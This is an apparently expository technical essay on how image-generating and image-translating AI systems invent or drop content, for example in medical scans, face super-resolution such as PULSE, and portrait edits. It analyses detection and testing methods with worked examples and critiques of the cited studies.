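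Patients having a breast MRI normally receive an injected contrast agent that makes tumours stand out. In *Can AI Detect What Is Not Injected?*, Heidarikahkesh, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) trained a system on paired scans to generate the contrast-enhanced image from scans taken without the agent. They then ran a lesion detector, which another group had trained on real contrast-enhanced scans, on 250 test cases. It found 91% of the 69 cancers on the real images and 84% on the generated ones. It found two cancers only on the generated images, which means it found seven only on the real ones.

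Pairs also cannot supply information that the input lacks. In one case in *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI*, the real contrast image showed dark areas inside a tumour, suggesting dead tissue. These areas were not clearly visible in the pre-injection scan and did not appear in the generated image. The system also produced some false bright regions and left some tumours only partly enhanced.

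### Tying the output to the input

Another remedy is a loss that penalises differences between a scan and its translation. Moriakov and colleagues tested its effect on brain scans, using left-right mirroring as the relabelling. Brains are nearly symmetrical, so mirroring hardly changes the distribution, but it puts a tumour on the wrong side. The researchers trained four systems with different weights on this loss, then compared the total loss for the normal and mirrored outputs. The table also gives the accuracy of the T1-to-FLAIR translations in decibels, where higher is better.

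| Weight of the extra loss | Total loss | Total loss, mirrored | Accuracy (dB) | Accuracy, mirrored (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 23.8 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 2.31 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 4.62 | 24.0 | 15.2 |
| 40 | 3.36 | 11.27 | 24.6 | 16.0 |

Without the extra loss, mirroring raised the total loss by only about a fifth, even though the mean squared error of the translation grew roughly sevenfold. When the extra loss had a weight of 10, mirroring raised the total fivefold. The extra loss thus penalised mirroring much more heavily, but it barely improved the accuracy of the normal translations.

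It gives weaker protection against small lesions. Moriakov and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the total loss can rise when a relabelling φ acts on the source images:

L(relabelled) ≤ max(*C*, 1) · L(original) + 2α · 𝔼‖φ(*x*) − *x*‖.

Here α is the weight of the extra loss, and *C* limits how much undoing φ can magnify the difference between two images. The last term depends on how much φ changes an image on average. A tumour that covers 1% of a scan and alters the brightness there by a third of the full range changes the average pixel by only about 0.3% of that range. Raising α increases the penalty but also penalises correct translations, because a T1 scan is supposed to look different from a FLAIR scan. Moriakov and colleagues therefore advise against using CycleGAN in critical tasks such as medical imaging when the two kinds of image differ substantially.

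### An independent detector

A separate detector can check directly whether a tumour in the source is still there in the translation. This preservation test rejects the swap in every row of the four-scan example. Cohen and colleagues used the same kind of test to find the bias in CycleGAN, with a classifier that was wrong about one scan in five. A weak detector can reveal a trend over hundreds of scans, but its result for a single patient should not be trusted.

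A detector can miss a lesion that is present in the image. In the breast study, cancers stood out less from their surroundings on the generated images, and the detector had never been trained on such images, so some of the seven cancers it missed may have been present but faint. A detector also checks only the feature it was built to find. If it reports whether a scan contains a tumour but not where, a scan with the brain mirrored would still pass the check.

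### Tumours with no counterpart

StegoGAN's separate path for unmatched features also reduces the incentive to invent tumours. During training, the system adds a target image's unmatched features when it translates a source image, so the generator can fool the discriminator without inventing a tumour. The system also makes a second translation without those features, which must match the first everywhere else. The user gets this second version.

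Wu and colleagues adapted the brain-scan experiment to test it. The 800 T1 source scans used for training were all healthy, but 60% of the 800 FLAIR target scans had tumours. The 335 test scans were also healthy, so any tumour in the output was invented. An existing tumour detector marked 1.1 pixels in every 10,000 as tumour in StegoGAN's images, compared with 21.9 for CycleGAN and 15.1 for the best of four other methods. The share of scans with tumours was 22.7% for CycleGAN and only slightly lower, at 21.8%, for the best of those four. Matching the target distribution exactly would have required tumours in 60% of the scans, so even CycleGAN matched it only partly. StegoGAN's images were also closer to the true scans, with a typical pixel error of 36.3 against 39.9.

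The gain was larger on maps. Wu and colleagues trained the systems on French aerial photographs and on maps with printed place names, then tested them against maps without names. StegoGAN got 66% of pixels almost exactly right, compared with 55% for the next best method and 15% for CycleGAN.

Because every test brain was healthy, the experiment could not show whether StegoGAN preserves real tumours. It learns to treat tumours as features that the source never contains, so it might well remove one from the scan of a patient who has one. The method also needs tuning, since deciding which features have no counterpart is partly a matter of judgement. A stricter setting makes the images look better but leaves more invented features in them.

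### Finding invented structures without the true scan

If the true scan is available, the best approach is to compare small areas. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, 2026) shows a CT image in which a neural network had turned one continuous loop of bowel into two. The error became clear only next to the real scan, so their method compares the two scans patch by patch instead of scoring the whole image. In clinical use, though, a scan is usually generated because nobody has taken the real one.

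Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGen*, trained a detector that needs only the generated scan and the input. The main obstacle was a lack of labelled examples. When two experts marked the invented areas in 50 images, their agreement was just 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Kim and colleagues therefore made the errors themselves. They degraded 1,450 sharp brain scans to imitate a cheap low-field scanner, then used a generative model to restore each one in three ways:

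- normally, without deliberate errors
- with one to three patches that contradict the degraded input
- with one to three patches that are wrong but still agree with the degraded input

The errors changed the shape of folds and cavities in the brain, or added new structures. Two experts who tried to tell the altered scans from normal restorations were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

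Kim and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty image a higher score than a sound one, where guessing gives 0.5. Their detector reached 0.91 for errors that contradict the input and 0.77 for errors consistent with it. On 300 outputs from three real restoration systems, it reached 0.73. Seven standard measures of image quality scored between 0.42 and 0.58 on the same outputs, even though they compare each output with the true scan.

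An AUC of 0.73 is useful for deciding which scans to check first, but far too low for clearing a scan as safe. The figure is uncertain because people labelled the 300 real outputs by hand. The experts' poor agreement on the other 50 images shows how difficult this labelling is. The study covers altered brain structures in general, so the detection rate for tumours could be quite different.

A detector can also use the round trip itself as evidence. In *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied microscope images of tissue that a neural network had coloured to imitate pathologists' dyes. They translated each image back to its unstained form and forward again for five cycles, then trained a classifier on the sequence of images. Small errors built up with each cycle, and the classifier did significantly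 better than with a single pass. It correctly sorted 99.8% of about 2,100 kidney images and 97.8% of about 2,400 lung images. It also rejected images that pathologists had accepted but that had missing cell nuclei.

Those figures probably overstate how well it would find a single invented cell. The bad images came from networks that Huang and colleagues had stopped training early, and the good ones from fully trained networks, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the two kinds of network apart. It did also reject images from a network that had failed differently, by overfitting to a few examples. But repeating the cycle would not help detect a consistent swap, because if G′ and F′ have zero cycle loss, every cycle reproduces the same two images and no error builds up.

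## Enlarged photographs: agreement with the input and the use of symmetry

CycleGAN has to learn how to reverse the translation of a scan because nobody can write down the steps, but an enlarged photograph can be reversed by shrinking it. Super-resolution software turns a small or blurred picture into a large, sharp one, and the check shrinks the result and compares it with the user's original. Shrinking follows a fixed formula, so it cannot learn to decode a hidden signal. A failed check means that the enlargement disagrees with its source, but a passed check is much weaker evidence that the enlargement is correct.

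### A face that shrinks to the right picture

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, built an enlargement method around this check. PULSE relies on StyleGAN, a network from Nvidia that turns a list of random numbers *z* into a realistic face G(*z*). Given a small picture *y*, PULSE adjusts *z* in 100 steps, looking for a face that shrinks back to *y* within a tolerance ε:

‖DS(G(*z*)) − *y*‖ ≤ ε,

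where DS stands for shrinking. The method needs no true large photograph.

Forty people used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate faces that PULSE and other methods had enlarged eightfold. PULSE averaged 3.60, close to the 3.74 for real photographs and well above the 2.92 for the best earlier method. Every image in the comparison passed the shrink-back check, including those from a method that merely repeats each pixel to make a bigger square. Those images averaged 1.01, so passing the check does not show that a face looks convincing.

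In June 2020, someone gave PULSE a small picture of Barack Obama and got back the face of a white man. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) describes similar results for pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper in response. They first asked whether the search failed more often for some groups. The code they first released returned a face even when the search had found none within the tolerance, so some of the faces in circulation, perhaps including the one for Obama, may not have passed the check. They then tried 64-fold enlargement on a more balanced collection, with 100 photographs per group. PULSE found a matching face for 79% of Black people, 83% of white people and 87% to 90% of people in each of the other five groups. They concluded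 that these differences were not the main cause of the bias. Starting the search from more random points made no difference.

The most likely source was StyleGAN. Menon and colleagues cite a study in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% were Black. When many faces fit the small picture, the search tends to find the kind that StyleGAN produces most often. Their original tests were unlikely to reveal this because almost 90% of the faces in the test collection were white.

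They also published a model card, a short statement of what a system is for. It describes this version of PULSE as purely an art project that makes imaginary faces, and as unsuitable for identifying anyone. Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* reports their email explaining that PULSE had no training data of its own and took its faces from StyleGAN. According to The Register, they had also written to the Nvidia researchers who developed StyleGAN and received no reply.

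### Changes that disappear in shrinking

A little arithmetic explains why a wrong face can pass. Write the large picture as a list of pixel values *x* and the shrinking as a matrix A, so that the small picture is *y* = A*x*. If *n* is any pattern of changes for which A*n* = 0, then

A(*x* + *n*) = A*x* + A*n* = *y*.

Adding *n* changes the large picture but not the small one. The set of all such patterns is the null space of A.

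In the simplest case, A averages a block of 2 × 2 pixels into one.

| Block | Top row | Bottom row | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 100 |
| Vertical edge | 160, 40 | 160, 40 | 100 |
| Horizontal edge | 160, 160 | 40, 40 | 100 |
| Diagonal pattern | 160, 40 | 40, 160 | 100 |

Each patterned block is the flat one plus four changes that add up to zero, such as (60, −60, 60, −60) for the vertical edge. Any four changes that add up to zero are in the null space. If brightness is a whole number from 0 to 255, about 8.75 million different blocks average exactly 100. The check does catch changes that don't add up to zero, such as brightening one pixel of the flat block by 40, which raises the average to 110.

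PULSE can enlarge a picture from 16 × 16 to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. In each colour channel, the small picture has 256 values and the large one has 1,048,576, so more than 99.9% of the independent ways to change the large picture are in the null space. (PULSE's shrinking formula weights pixels unevenly instead of taking a plain average, but the count is the same.) Most of those changes would look like noise, and the face generator rules them out, but it still allows changes of identity. Menon and colleagues show several clearly different faces that all shrink to the same small picture.

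Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, work out how large such errors can be. For a given measurement, they consider every realistic image that could have produced it, allowing for noise, and take the largest distance *d* between any two of them. A realistic reconstruction that agrees with the measurement cannot be wrong by more than *d*. Software that agrees with the measurement and always gives a single answer must be wrong by about *d*/2 or more for some true image.

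To see why, suppose that only the vertical and the horizontal edge are realistic in the 2 × 2 block. The distance between them, the square root of the summed squared differences, is about 170, so any answer is at least 85 away from one of them. A better network cannot lower this bound without a better measurement or further knowledge of the scene. In practice *d* has to be estimated from a sample of images, and the estimate is too low if the sample lacks the relevant ones. A collection with few Black faces would presumably make PULSE's possible errors look smaller than they are.

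### Hallucination maps

Medical scanners also record only part of the information in an image, especially when doctors want to shorten the scan. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split a reconstruction into the part that the measurement determines and the part in the null space:

*x*_measured = A⁺A*x* and *x*_null = *x* − A⁺A*x*.

A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which turns a measurement into the smallest image that agrees with it, adding nothing from the null space. For the 2 × 2 block, it sets all four pixels to the average value, so the vertical edge splits into a flat block of 100s and the pattern (60, −60, 60, −60).

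They then map the errors in each part. The measurement-space map shows where the measured part of the reconstruction differs from what the scanner recorded. It amounts to a pixel-by-pixel shrink-back check and can be drawn without the true image. The null-space map shows how the invented part differs from the corresponding part of the true image, so it requires that image. If the scene contains the vertical edge and the software returns the horizontal one, the measurement-space map is zero everywhere, while the null-space map shows errors of 120 and −120 at two of the four pixels.

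If the true image is available, an ordinary error map would reveal those errors too. The null-space map is useful because it separates errors the software introduced from errors with other causes. Bhadra and colleagues simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual data and added disturbances to the signal. In one example, the disturbances produced a false structure in all three reconstructions they compared. The structure appeared in the error map but not in the null-space map, so the software had not introduced it.

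One of the three methods was a neural network trained on 2,500 scans of adult brains, and the other two used no training images. Within the regions identified from the null-space maps, the similarity of the network's reconstructions to the true images was 0.84 on 69 new adult scans, against 0.73 and 0.71 for the other methods. On 69 scans of children who had undergone epilepsy surgery, the network's score fell to 0.75, close to the others' 0.76 and 0.73. In one child's scan, the network also added distinct structures that appeared in neither of the other reconstructions.

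Measures for enlarged photographs also depend on the true image. *Hallucination Score* (2025) notes that quality measures which tolerate plausible variation do not detect invented content well. *VHA* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to write questions about the enlarged and true photographs and answer each question for both. Its scores correlate well with human judgements, but a tester who has only the small picture cannot use it.

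### What a shifted copy can add

General knowledge about pictures can supply some of the information missing from the measurement. For example, a photograph of a street, shifted slightly to one side, is still a plausible photograph of a street. *Equivariant Imaging* (Chen, Tachella and Davies, 2021) uses this symmetry to train a reconstruction network without any true images.

A camera that averages a row of four pixels in pairs records (160, 40, 100, 100) as (100, 100), the same as a flat grey row. If the scene moves one pixel to the right, with the last pixel wrapping round to the front, the camera receives (100, 160, 40, 100) and records (130, 70). The contrast between the bright and dark pixels was in the null space before the move, but now it affects the output. Measuring the moved scene T*x* with A is the same as measuring the original scene *x* with a different instrument, AT, which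 has a different null space.

Nobody can go back and move the scene in an old photograph, but a training program can move its own reconstruction:

1. The network *f* reconstructs an image from the measurement, *x*₁ = *f*(*y*).
2. The program shifts or rotates it to get *x*₂ = T*x*₁.
3. It simulates a measurement of *x*₂, and the network reconstructs that too, giving *x*₃ = *f*(A*x*₂).
4. Training reduces ‖A*x*₁ − *y*‖² + α‖*x*₃ − *x*₂‖².

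The term before the plus sign measures agreement with the input, and the term after it is an equivariance test turned into a loss, with weight α. Suppose a camera has one dead pixel and the network always paints it black. The first term doesn't penalize this, because the camera recorded nothing there. But after a shift, the black spot lies over a working pixel and real content lies over the dead one. The network paints that content black, so *x*₃ no longer matches *x*₂ and the loss goes up.

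Chen, Tachella and Davies tried this with rotations on CT scans taken from only 50 angles, and with shifts on photographs missing 30% of their pixels. The table gives the accuracy in decibels, where a gain of 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in mean squared error.

| Task | Simple inversion | Agreement only | Agreement and symmetry | Trained on true images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT from 50 angles | 30.2 | 31.0 | 36.9 | 38.2 |
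| Missing pixels | 5.8 | 5.8 | 25.1 | 26.5 |

Training for agreement alone did not improve the missing pixels, as expected from the null-space argument. Adding symmetry brought the results close to those of a network trained on true images. However, each test used only ten pictures and noise-free measurements. *Robust Equivariant Imaging* (2021), which soon followed *Equivariant Imaging*, reports that the original method gets worse quickly when there is noise.

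### When symmetry adds nothing

A transformation exposes nothing new if the measurement commutes with it. This means that moving the scene and then measuring gives the same result as measuring first and then moving the measurement in a matching way, or AT = T′A. If A*n* = 0, then

A(T*n*) = T′(A*n*) = 0,

so the moved pattern is as invisible as before. Rotating the 2 × 2 block is an example, because the average does not depend on the order of the pixels. In the row of four, the fine stripes (160, 40, 160, 40) come out as (100, 100) both before and after the shift.

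If a shrinking formula removes every pattern finer than a certain width, all the lost detail behaves like those stripes. Chen, Tachella and Davies therefore say that shifts cannot help with super-resolution, deblurring or MRI. Real shrinking formulas don't remove fine patterns this cleanly, as the averaged pairs show, so shifts may reveal a little of the lost detail.

Even a useful symmetry must provide enough views of the image, so the number of transformations must be at least the number of pixels divided by the number of measurements. For PULSE's largest enlargement, the minimum is 4,096 transformations, and even that many may not be enough.

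The symmetry must also hold for the kind of picture being enlarged. Rotation can fail for digits, for instance, because a 6 turned upside down is a 9, and reflection can fail for text because mirrored lettering is not ordinary lettering.

### Flipping as a test

A tester who cannot retrain an enlarger can still check it for equivariance by enlarging the small picture and a flipped or rotated copy, undoing the flip or rotation in the second result, and comparing the two. Suppose the software turns every ambiguous grey pixel into a vertical edge with the dark side on the right. If the copy was flipped left to right, undoing the flip puts the dark side on the left, so the results differ and the software fails the test.

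But the software still passes the test if it turns Obama into a white man and the mirrored Obama into a mirror image of the same white man. The test also misses swapped tumours when the software makes the same swap in the mirrored image.

For editors that follow instructions, the tester must also adjust words such as "left" and "right". *SIGMA* (2026), which trains software to locate edited regions, found such expressions in 5.7% of its examples.

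Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) show in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* that a symmetry test misses a consistent error exactly when the error commutes with the transformation. They studied models that read charts, where a tester can change the data behind the chart and knows how the right answer must change. A model that reads every bar 10% too high passes a test that doubles the data, because 1.1 × 2*a* = 2 × 1.1*a*. It fails a test that adds 10 to every value, because its answer rises by 11 instead of 10. Together, the two tests catch every error that consists of a fixed factor, a fixed offset or both.

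The measurements broadly fit the rule. Khanbayov and Kurban collected wrong answers that a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had mostly repeated when they redrew the same chart in other styles. Multiplying the data exposed 57 of 64 such errors and adding a constant exposed 48 of 64, but swapping two labels exposed only 2 of 31. A model that always confuses A with B will still confuse them after a tester swaps the labels.

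On 150 charts with six categories, moving every label along by one place flagged 44.0%, while swapping two labels flagged 5.3%. Khanbayov and Kurban present this eightfold gain as a match for their theory, in which the swap misses 48 of the 720 possible relabellings and moving every label misses six. The match is probably a coincidence, because if models made all these relabellings equally often, both tests would catch more than 90% of them.

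Nobody has a comparable list of the errors an image generator can make. The rule still helps in choosing a test, which should use a transformation that the suspected error would not follow. A flip can expose a preference for one side of the picture, but it is a poor test for a wrong identity because that error doesn't depend on side.

### Estimating the size of the error

*Equivariant Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Inverse Problems* (Tachella and Pereyra, 2023) uses symmetry to estimate how far a reconstruction is from the truth. Ordinary bootstrapping treats the reconstruction as the true image, simulates new measurements of it, reconstructs those, and checks how much the results differ from the original reconstruction. This can badly underestimate errors in the null space. Suppose the measurement averages pairs of pixels, and a program restores each average as two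 equal pixels. The reconstructed row (160, 160, 40, 40) measures as (160, 40) and comes back unchanged, so the estimated error is zero, whatever the true scene was.

Tachella and Pereyra shift or rotate the reconstruction before each simulated measurement and reverse the move afterwards. Shifting the row by one pixel gives (40, 160, 160, 40). Its measurement is (100, 100), and the program reconstructs it as flat grey. This differs from the original reconstruction by 60 at every pixel, which gives a better idea of how much this program can lose.

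They repeated the procedure 100 times per image and used the spread of the results to define a region that should contain the true image with a stated probability. On handwritten digits, photographs with missing pixels and CT scans, the regions contained the true image about as often as stated. On the photographs and CT scans, regions from methods based on diffusion models, a common type of image generator, contained it far less often than stated.

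The choice of transformation mattered here too. In a deblurring test where both the blur and the network commuted with shifts, bootstrapping with shifts underestimated the error as badly as bootstrapping without them, while small rotations gave accurate estimates. Tachella and Pereyra tuned their transformations on 16 images per task with known answers, so the method still used some ground truth.

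Aldridge, Liaudat and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification*, calibrate the regions without true images by estimating the error from the measurements. The estimate ignores any error in the null space. This hardly matters for their dark matter maps, because the measurement there misses only the average level. For a 64-fold enlargement of a face, the estimate would ignore nearly everything that could be wrong. These bootstrap methods also need a formula for A, which exists for a scanner or for shrinking an image but not for an instruction such as "add a hat".

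### An enhanced frame from Minneapolis

In January 2026 US immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive-care nurse. Someone used AI to enhance a frame from grainy video of the shooting, and the enhanced image spread across social media. *'Misrepresent reality'* (Goldhamer and Chopra, 2026) reports that the image also reached the floor of the US Senate.

A careful viewer could spot errors in the enhanced picture. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* points out that one agent's hand is where a kneeling officer's head should be, and that the officer has no visible hands. Hany Farid, an image forensics specialist at Berkeley, identified the picture as an AI-enhanced version of a real video frame.

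A plausible mistake would have been harder to find. In a blurred frame a hand may cover only a few pixels, and an enhancer could put a phone or a gun in the hand without changing those pixels much when the enlarged picture is shrunk back to its original size.

Other recordings of the same scene can settle such questions, because a camera in another position has a different null space. PolitiFact (2026) used videos to check an AI image of the shooting that had been shared as a real photo. The road surface in the image did not match the dirt and snow in the videos. PolitiFact also cites news reports saying that authenticated footage showed an agent removing Pretti's gun from its holster.

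## Portraits and prompts: unmentioned attributes and equivalent instructions

In July 2023 Rona Wang, an Asian-American who had recently graduated from MIT in computer science, uploaded a selfie in a red MIT sweatshirt to the image tool Playground AI and asked for a professional LinkedIn profile photo. The result was nearly identical, except that her skin was lighter and her eyes were blue. She said in The Boston Globe's *An MIT student asked AI to make her headshot more ‘professional.’* (2023) that the new features "made me look Caucasian".

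Playground AI's founder, Suhail Doshi, replied to her on Twitter within two hours. He wrote that the company was unhappy with the result, and that the models could not follow such an instruction and would pick something generic to fit the prompt. When The Boston Globe sent him questions, he asked in reply whether he should conclude that a die was biased if he rolled it once and got a 1.

He was right that one picture cannot establish a bias, which is a tendency, and Rona Wang herself said the result might have been a blip. But one picture can show that an edit was unfaithful. Wang had not asked for different skin or eyes, so changing them broke the preservation relation, regardless of what the tool would have produced on another run.

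### Fifty-four faces and 228 prompts

*New Job, New Gender?* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes BiasPainter, a tool that tests each model with 12,312 edits. It applies the rule that an edit should leave race, gender and age unchanged when the prompt is neutral about all three. Wang and colleagues called this rule a metamorphic relation in the first version of their paper, although it compares an output with its own input.

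The researchers chose 54 photographs from a public collection of faces, three for each combination of race (white, Black or East Asian), gender, and age group (young, middle-aged or elderly). Their prompts name 62 professions, 57 objects, 70 personality traits and 39 activities, in forms such as "a person who is a lawyer" or "a person with a book". Ten people rated how strongly each word related to race, gender or age on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped any word that averaged above 3. They ran every photograph with every prompt through six models: Midjourney, DALL-E 2, InstructPix2Pix and three versions of Stable Diffusion.

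Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, estimates the person's gender and age before and after the edit. BiasPainter uses skin tone as a stand-in for race. It finds the face, cuts out the background, eyes and mouth, and averages the brightness of the remaining pixels. Each pair of pictures then gets three scores:

- gender: +1 if a man became a woman, −1 if a woman became a man, 0 otherwise
- age: (age after − age before) / 25
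- skin tone: (brightness after − brightness before) / 20

A score of 1 or −1 is supposed to mark a clear change. Twenty-five years is roughly the gap between neighbouring age groups, and the white and Black people in the original photographs differed by 30 brightness levels on average. A prompt's word score is the average of its scores over all the photographs, and the model's score is the average absolute value of the word scores.

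Some of the average changes were very large. Stable Diffusion 2.1 made people about 32 years older when prompted for an artist and about 30 years younger when prompted with "childish". When prompted for an electrician, Stable Diffusion 1.5 lightened skin by 28 levels, nearly the whole gap between the white and Black people in the photographs. InstructPix2Pix darkened skin by 44 levels when prompted for a bartender. Prompts for nurses, secretaries and receptionists tended to turn men into women, while those for pilots, presidents and CEOs tended to turn women into men. Overall, the three Stable Diffusion models scored 0.65 or 0.66, Midjourney and DALL-E 2 scored 0.55, and InstructPix2Pix scored 0.42.

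The published gender scores don't fit the formula. Half of the photographs show women, so a model that turned every man into a woman and left the women unchanged would score 0.5. But several words have scores of 1.0, so the researchers probably averaged over only some of the photographs.

The ranking of the models may also depend partly on settings. Stable Diffusion edits a photograph by adding noise to it and then redrawing it to fit the prompt. The noise strength ranges from 0, which leaves the photograph unchanged, to 1, which replaces it entirely. Wang and colleagues used 0.75 for two of the Stable Diffusion models, so much of the face had to be redrawn. InstructPix2Pix, which had the lowest score, was built to follow editing instructions.

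They also added a request to keep the person's gender, race and age to the prompts with the most extreme profession scores. The average score for these prompts fell for every model, from 0.98 to 0.40 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only from 0.90 to 0.79 for version 2.1. Since they had picked the most extreme words, some of the fall would probably have happened on a second run even without the request. For one Midjourney prompt, the gender score went from −1.0 to 1.0, so the request seems to have replaced one error with its opposite.

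### The human check

Wang and colleagues checked BiasPainter's verdicts by showing 300 pairs of pictures to five people. For each attribute, they used 50 pairs the tool had flagged, 25 in each direction, and 50 it had passed. They report that the tool agreed with the human judges 90.8% of the time. No whole number of pairs out of 300 gives that percentage, but 109 out of 120 does. They may have carried the figure over from the first version of the paper, which reports the same percentage for a smaller check with two judges and 120 pairs.

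Either way, the check left out the doubtful cases. For age and skin tone, it used only pairs with scores above 1, below −1 or within 0.2 of zero. So the judges never saw a pair in which the estimated age had changed by 5 to 25 years, where most of the mistakes are likely. The single accuracy figure also doesn't show how many of the flagged pairs were false alarms.

In a separate check of Face++, ten judges reviewed its estimates for 54 photographs. They accepted every gender estimate, but for three photographs, most of them rejected the age estimate. In one case, Face++ estimated that a woman from the young group was 48. The photographs were real, and the judges saw the estimates before giving their opinions, so the check provides little evidence of how well Face++ performs on generated faces.

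### What BiasPainter would miss

BiasPainter removes the eyes before measuring skin tone, so it cannot detect that Rona Wang's brown eyes turned blue. It would detect her lighter skin, but studio lighting might also brighten the skin in a faithful professional portrait, and average brightness can't distinguish a change in lighting from a change in skin tone. An editor could also replace an East Asian woman with a white woman of the same age, and the pair would pass if their skin was equally bright.

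A stranger of the same race, gender and age would also pass. For someone who wants a profile photo, getting a stranger's face is worse than looking five years older. A face-recognition network could detect this failure by scoring how likely two pictures are to show the same person. *Deep Curvilinear Editing* (Aoshima and Matsubara, 2022) used such a score on edited portraits, alongside scores for age and gender.

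Prompts, as well as detectors, can cause false alarms. The list of objects includes makeup and a dress, and a detector might classify a man wearing both as a woman even if the editor had added only what the prompt named. It is also debatable whether "childish" is neutral about age.

Word scores can also miss errors that cancel out. If a prompt turns ten men into women and ten women into men, the word looks unbiased, but all twenty edits are unfaithful. Someone checking an editor should therefore count the pairs that changed in either direction. Wang and colleagues mention a large number of highly biased images but don't give the share.

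### Different sentences for the same picture

Preservation tests use one instruction at a time. Another approach gives a model two instructions that mean the same thing and compares the results. *Automated Testing Method for Text-to-Image Software* (Gu, 2024) includes an example with four near-identical sentences about a man watching a bird standing on a stone. Two of the pictures had no man, one had no bird, and only one had everything described.

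Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *MetaLogic*, use the laws of logic to write such pairs. They tested two models that generate pictures from text alone, Flux.dev and DALL-E 3, so their results concern generation, not editing. The table gives an example of each rule and the share of picture pairs that disagreed.

| Rule | One prompt | Equivalent prompt | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | A cat and a dog | It is not the case that there is not a cat and a dog | 52% |
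| Commutative | A cat and a dog | A dog and a cat | 54% |
| De Morgan | It is not the case that there is no cat and no dog, and no dog and no cat | There isn't no cat and no dog, or there isn't no dog and no cat | 59% |
| Associative | Both a cat and a dog, along with an apple | A cat, along with both a dog and an apple | 73% |
| Distributive | A cat with either both a dog and an apple or both an apple and a dog | A cat with both a dog and an apple, or a cat with both an apple and a dog | 86% |

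The odd wording is partly deliberate. "A cat or a dog" can be drawn correctly in two ways, so two correct pictures could disagree. Shen and colleagues avoid this by putting the same animals on both sides of each "or". Other versions of the prompts add positions, such as a cat on the left and a dog on the right, or numbers up to ten. An object-detection program, Florence-2, then lists what each picture contains and where. The pair fails if the pictures differ in objects, counts or requested positions.

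Across 800 pairs of prompts, the overall disagreement rate was 59% for Flux.dev and 71% for DALL-E 3. Flux.dev's rate was 21% for plain "and" prompts, but adding left and right raised it to 85%. The most common faults were missing objects, duplicated objects, and objects in the wrong place. With the most convoluted sentences, the models sometimes drew text, including parts of the prompt, instead of the scene.

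Some of these disagreements are probably false alarms. Read strictly, the De Morgan prompts allow a picture with only a cat, because they rule out only a scene with neither animal, so they have the same problem as "or". The printed template for numbers is also wrong, since it pairs "a cat and two dogs" with "two cats and a dog". This may be a misprint, because the example in the text is correct. But the template is valid when both numbers are one, and that is where disagreement was lowest, at about 10%. If the template was used as printed, it would explain at least part of the steep rise after that.

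A bigger gap is that Shen and colleagues report no baseline for running the same prompt twice. Suppose a model gets 12% of its pictures wrong at random, however the user words the request. In a pair, the chance that exactly one picture is wrong is

2 × 0.12 × 0.88 ≈ 0.21,

which is the rate for Flux.dev on plain "and" prompts. That result therefore gives no reason to think the rewording itself caused any trouble. It does show that the model is unreliable, which matters to a user just as much, but a developer would look for a different cause.

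The researchers inspected samples of ten flagged pairs and judged about 90% of the flags genuine. They don't report a similar inspection of the pairs that passed. A pair would pass if both pictures lacked the dog, because they would still agree with each other.

### One request or several

For an editor, equivalent instructions can be different ways of producing the same picture. Under the composition identity, independent edits *A* and *B* should give the same result in either order or as a single request. This should be a sharper test than MetaLogic because the source photograph fixes nearly everything that the edits don't change, whereas two correct pictures of a cat and a dog can have entirely different backgrounds.

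Several groups have compared a single request with a series of steps, mainly to see which works better. In *Complex-Edit*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write eight simple instructions for each of 1,062 images and merge them into one long request. They point out that applying the instructions in turn should be equivalent to carrying out the merged request. But the step-by-step results got steadily worse as the number of steps grew, even with Imagen 3 and SeedEdit, the strongest editors they tested this way. Both methods lost parts of the original picture, but editing in steps also built up visible distortions. Even generating several candidates at each step and keeping the best barely brought the open models up to the level of one direct attempt.

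GPT-4o also did the scoring, from 0 to 10. Its scores correlated only moderately with human preferences, at 0.47 for following the instruction and 0.53 for preserving the rest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *EdiVal-Agent* that such models often miss small local changes, which matter most for preservation.

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2026) had an exact target to compare with in *Towards Robust Sequential Decomposition for Complex Image Editing*. They built rooms full of objects in Blender, a 3D graphics program, and moved, recoloured or replaced the objects by command, so the program could draw the correct result. Each task combined at least three changes, and some had more than a dozen. In half the tasks the changes were independent, and in the other half at least one referred to an earlier change. The table gives average scores out of 10 from GPT-5, which judged whether the result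 contained all the requested changes and no others.

| Editor | Independent, one request | Independent, in steps | Dependent, one request | Dependent, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.35 | 4.61 | 3.77 | 3.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 3.88 | 4.09 | 3.23 | 3.28 |
| BAGEL | 2.43 | 2.24 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| BAGEL, trained on these tasks | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.91 | 4.14 |

Editing in steps hurt GPT-4o but slightly helped Gemini. It also helped BAGEL, an open model, but only after Zeng and colleagues had trained it on correct sequences. *From Plans to Pixels* (2026) also reports that planned, step-by-step editing follows complex instructions better than a single pass does. All the editors in the table are now out of date, and newer ones may behave differently.

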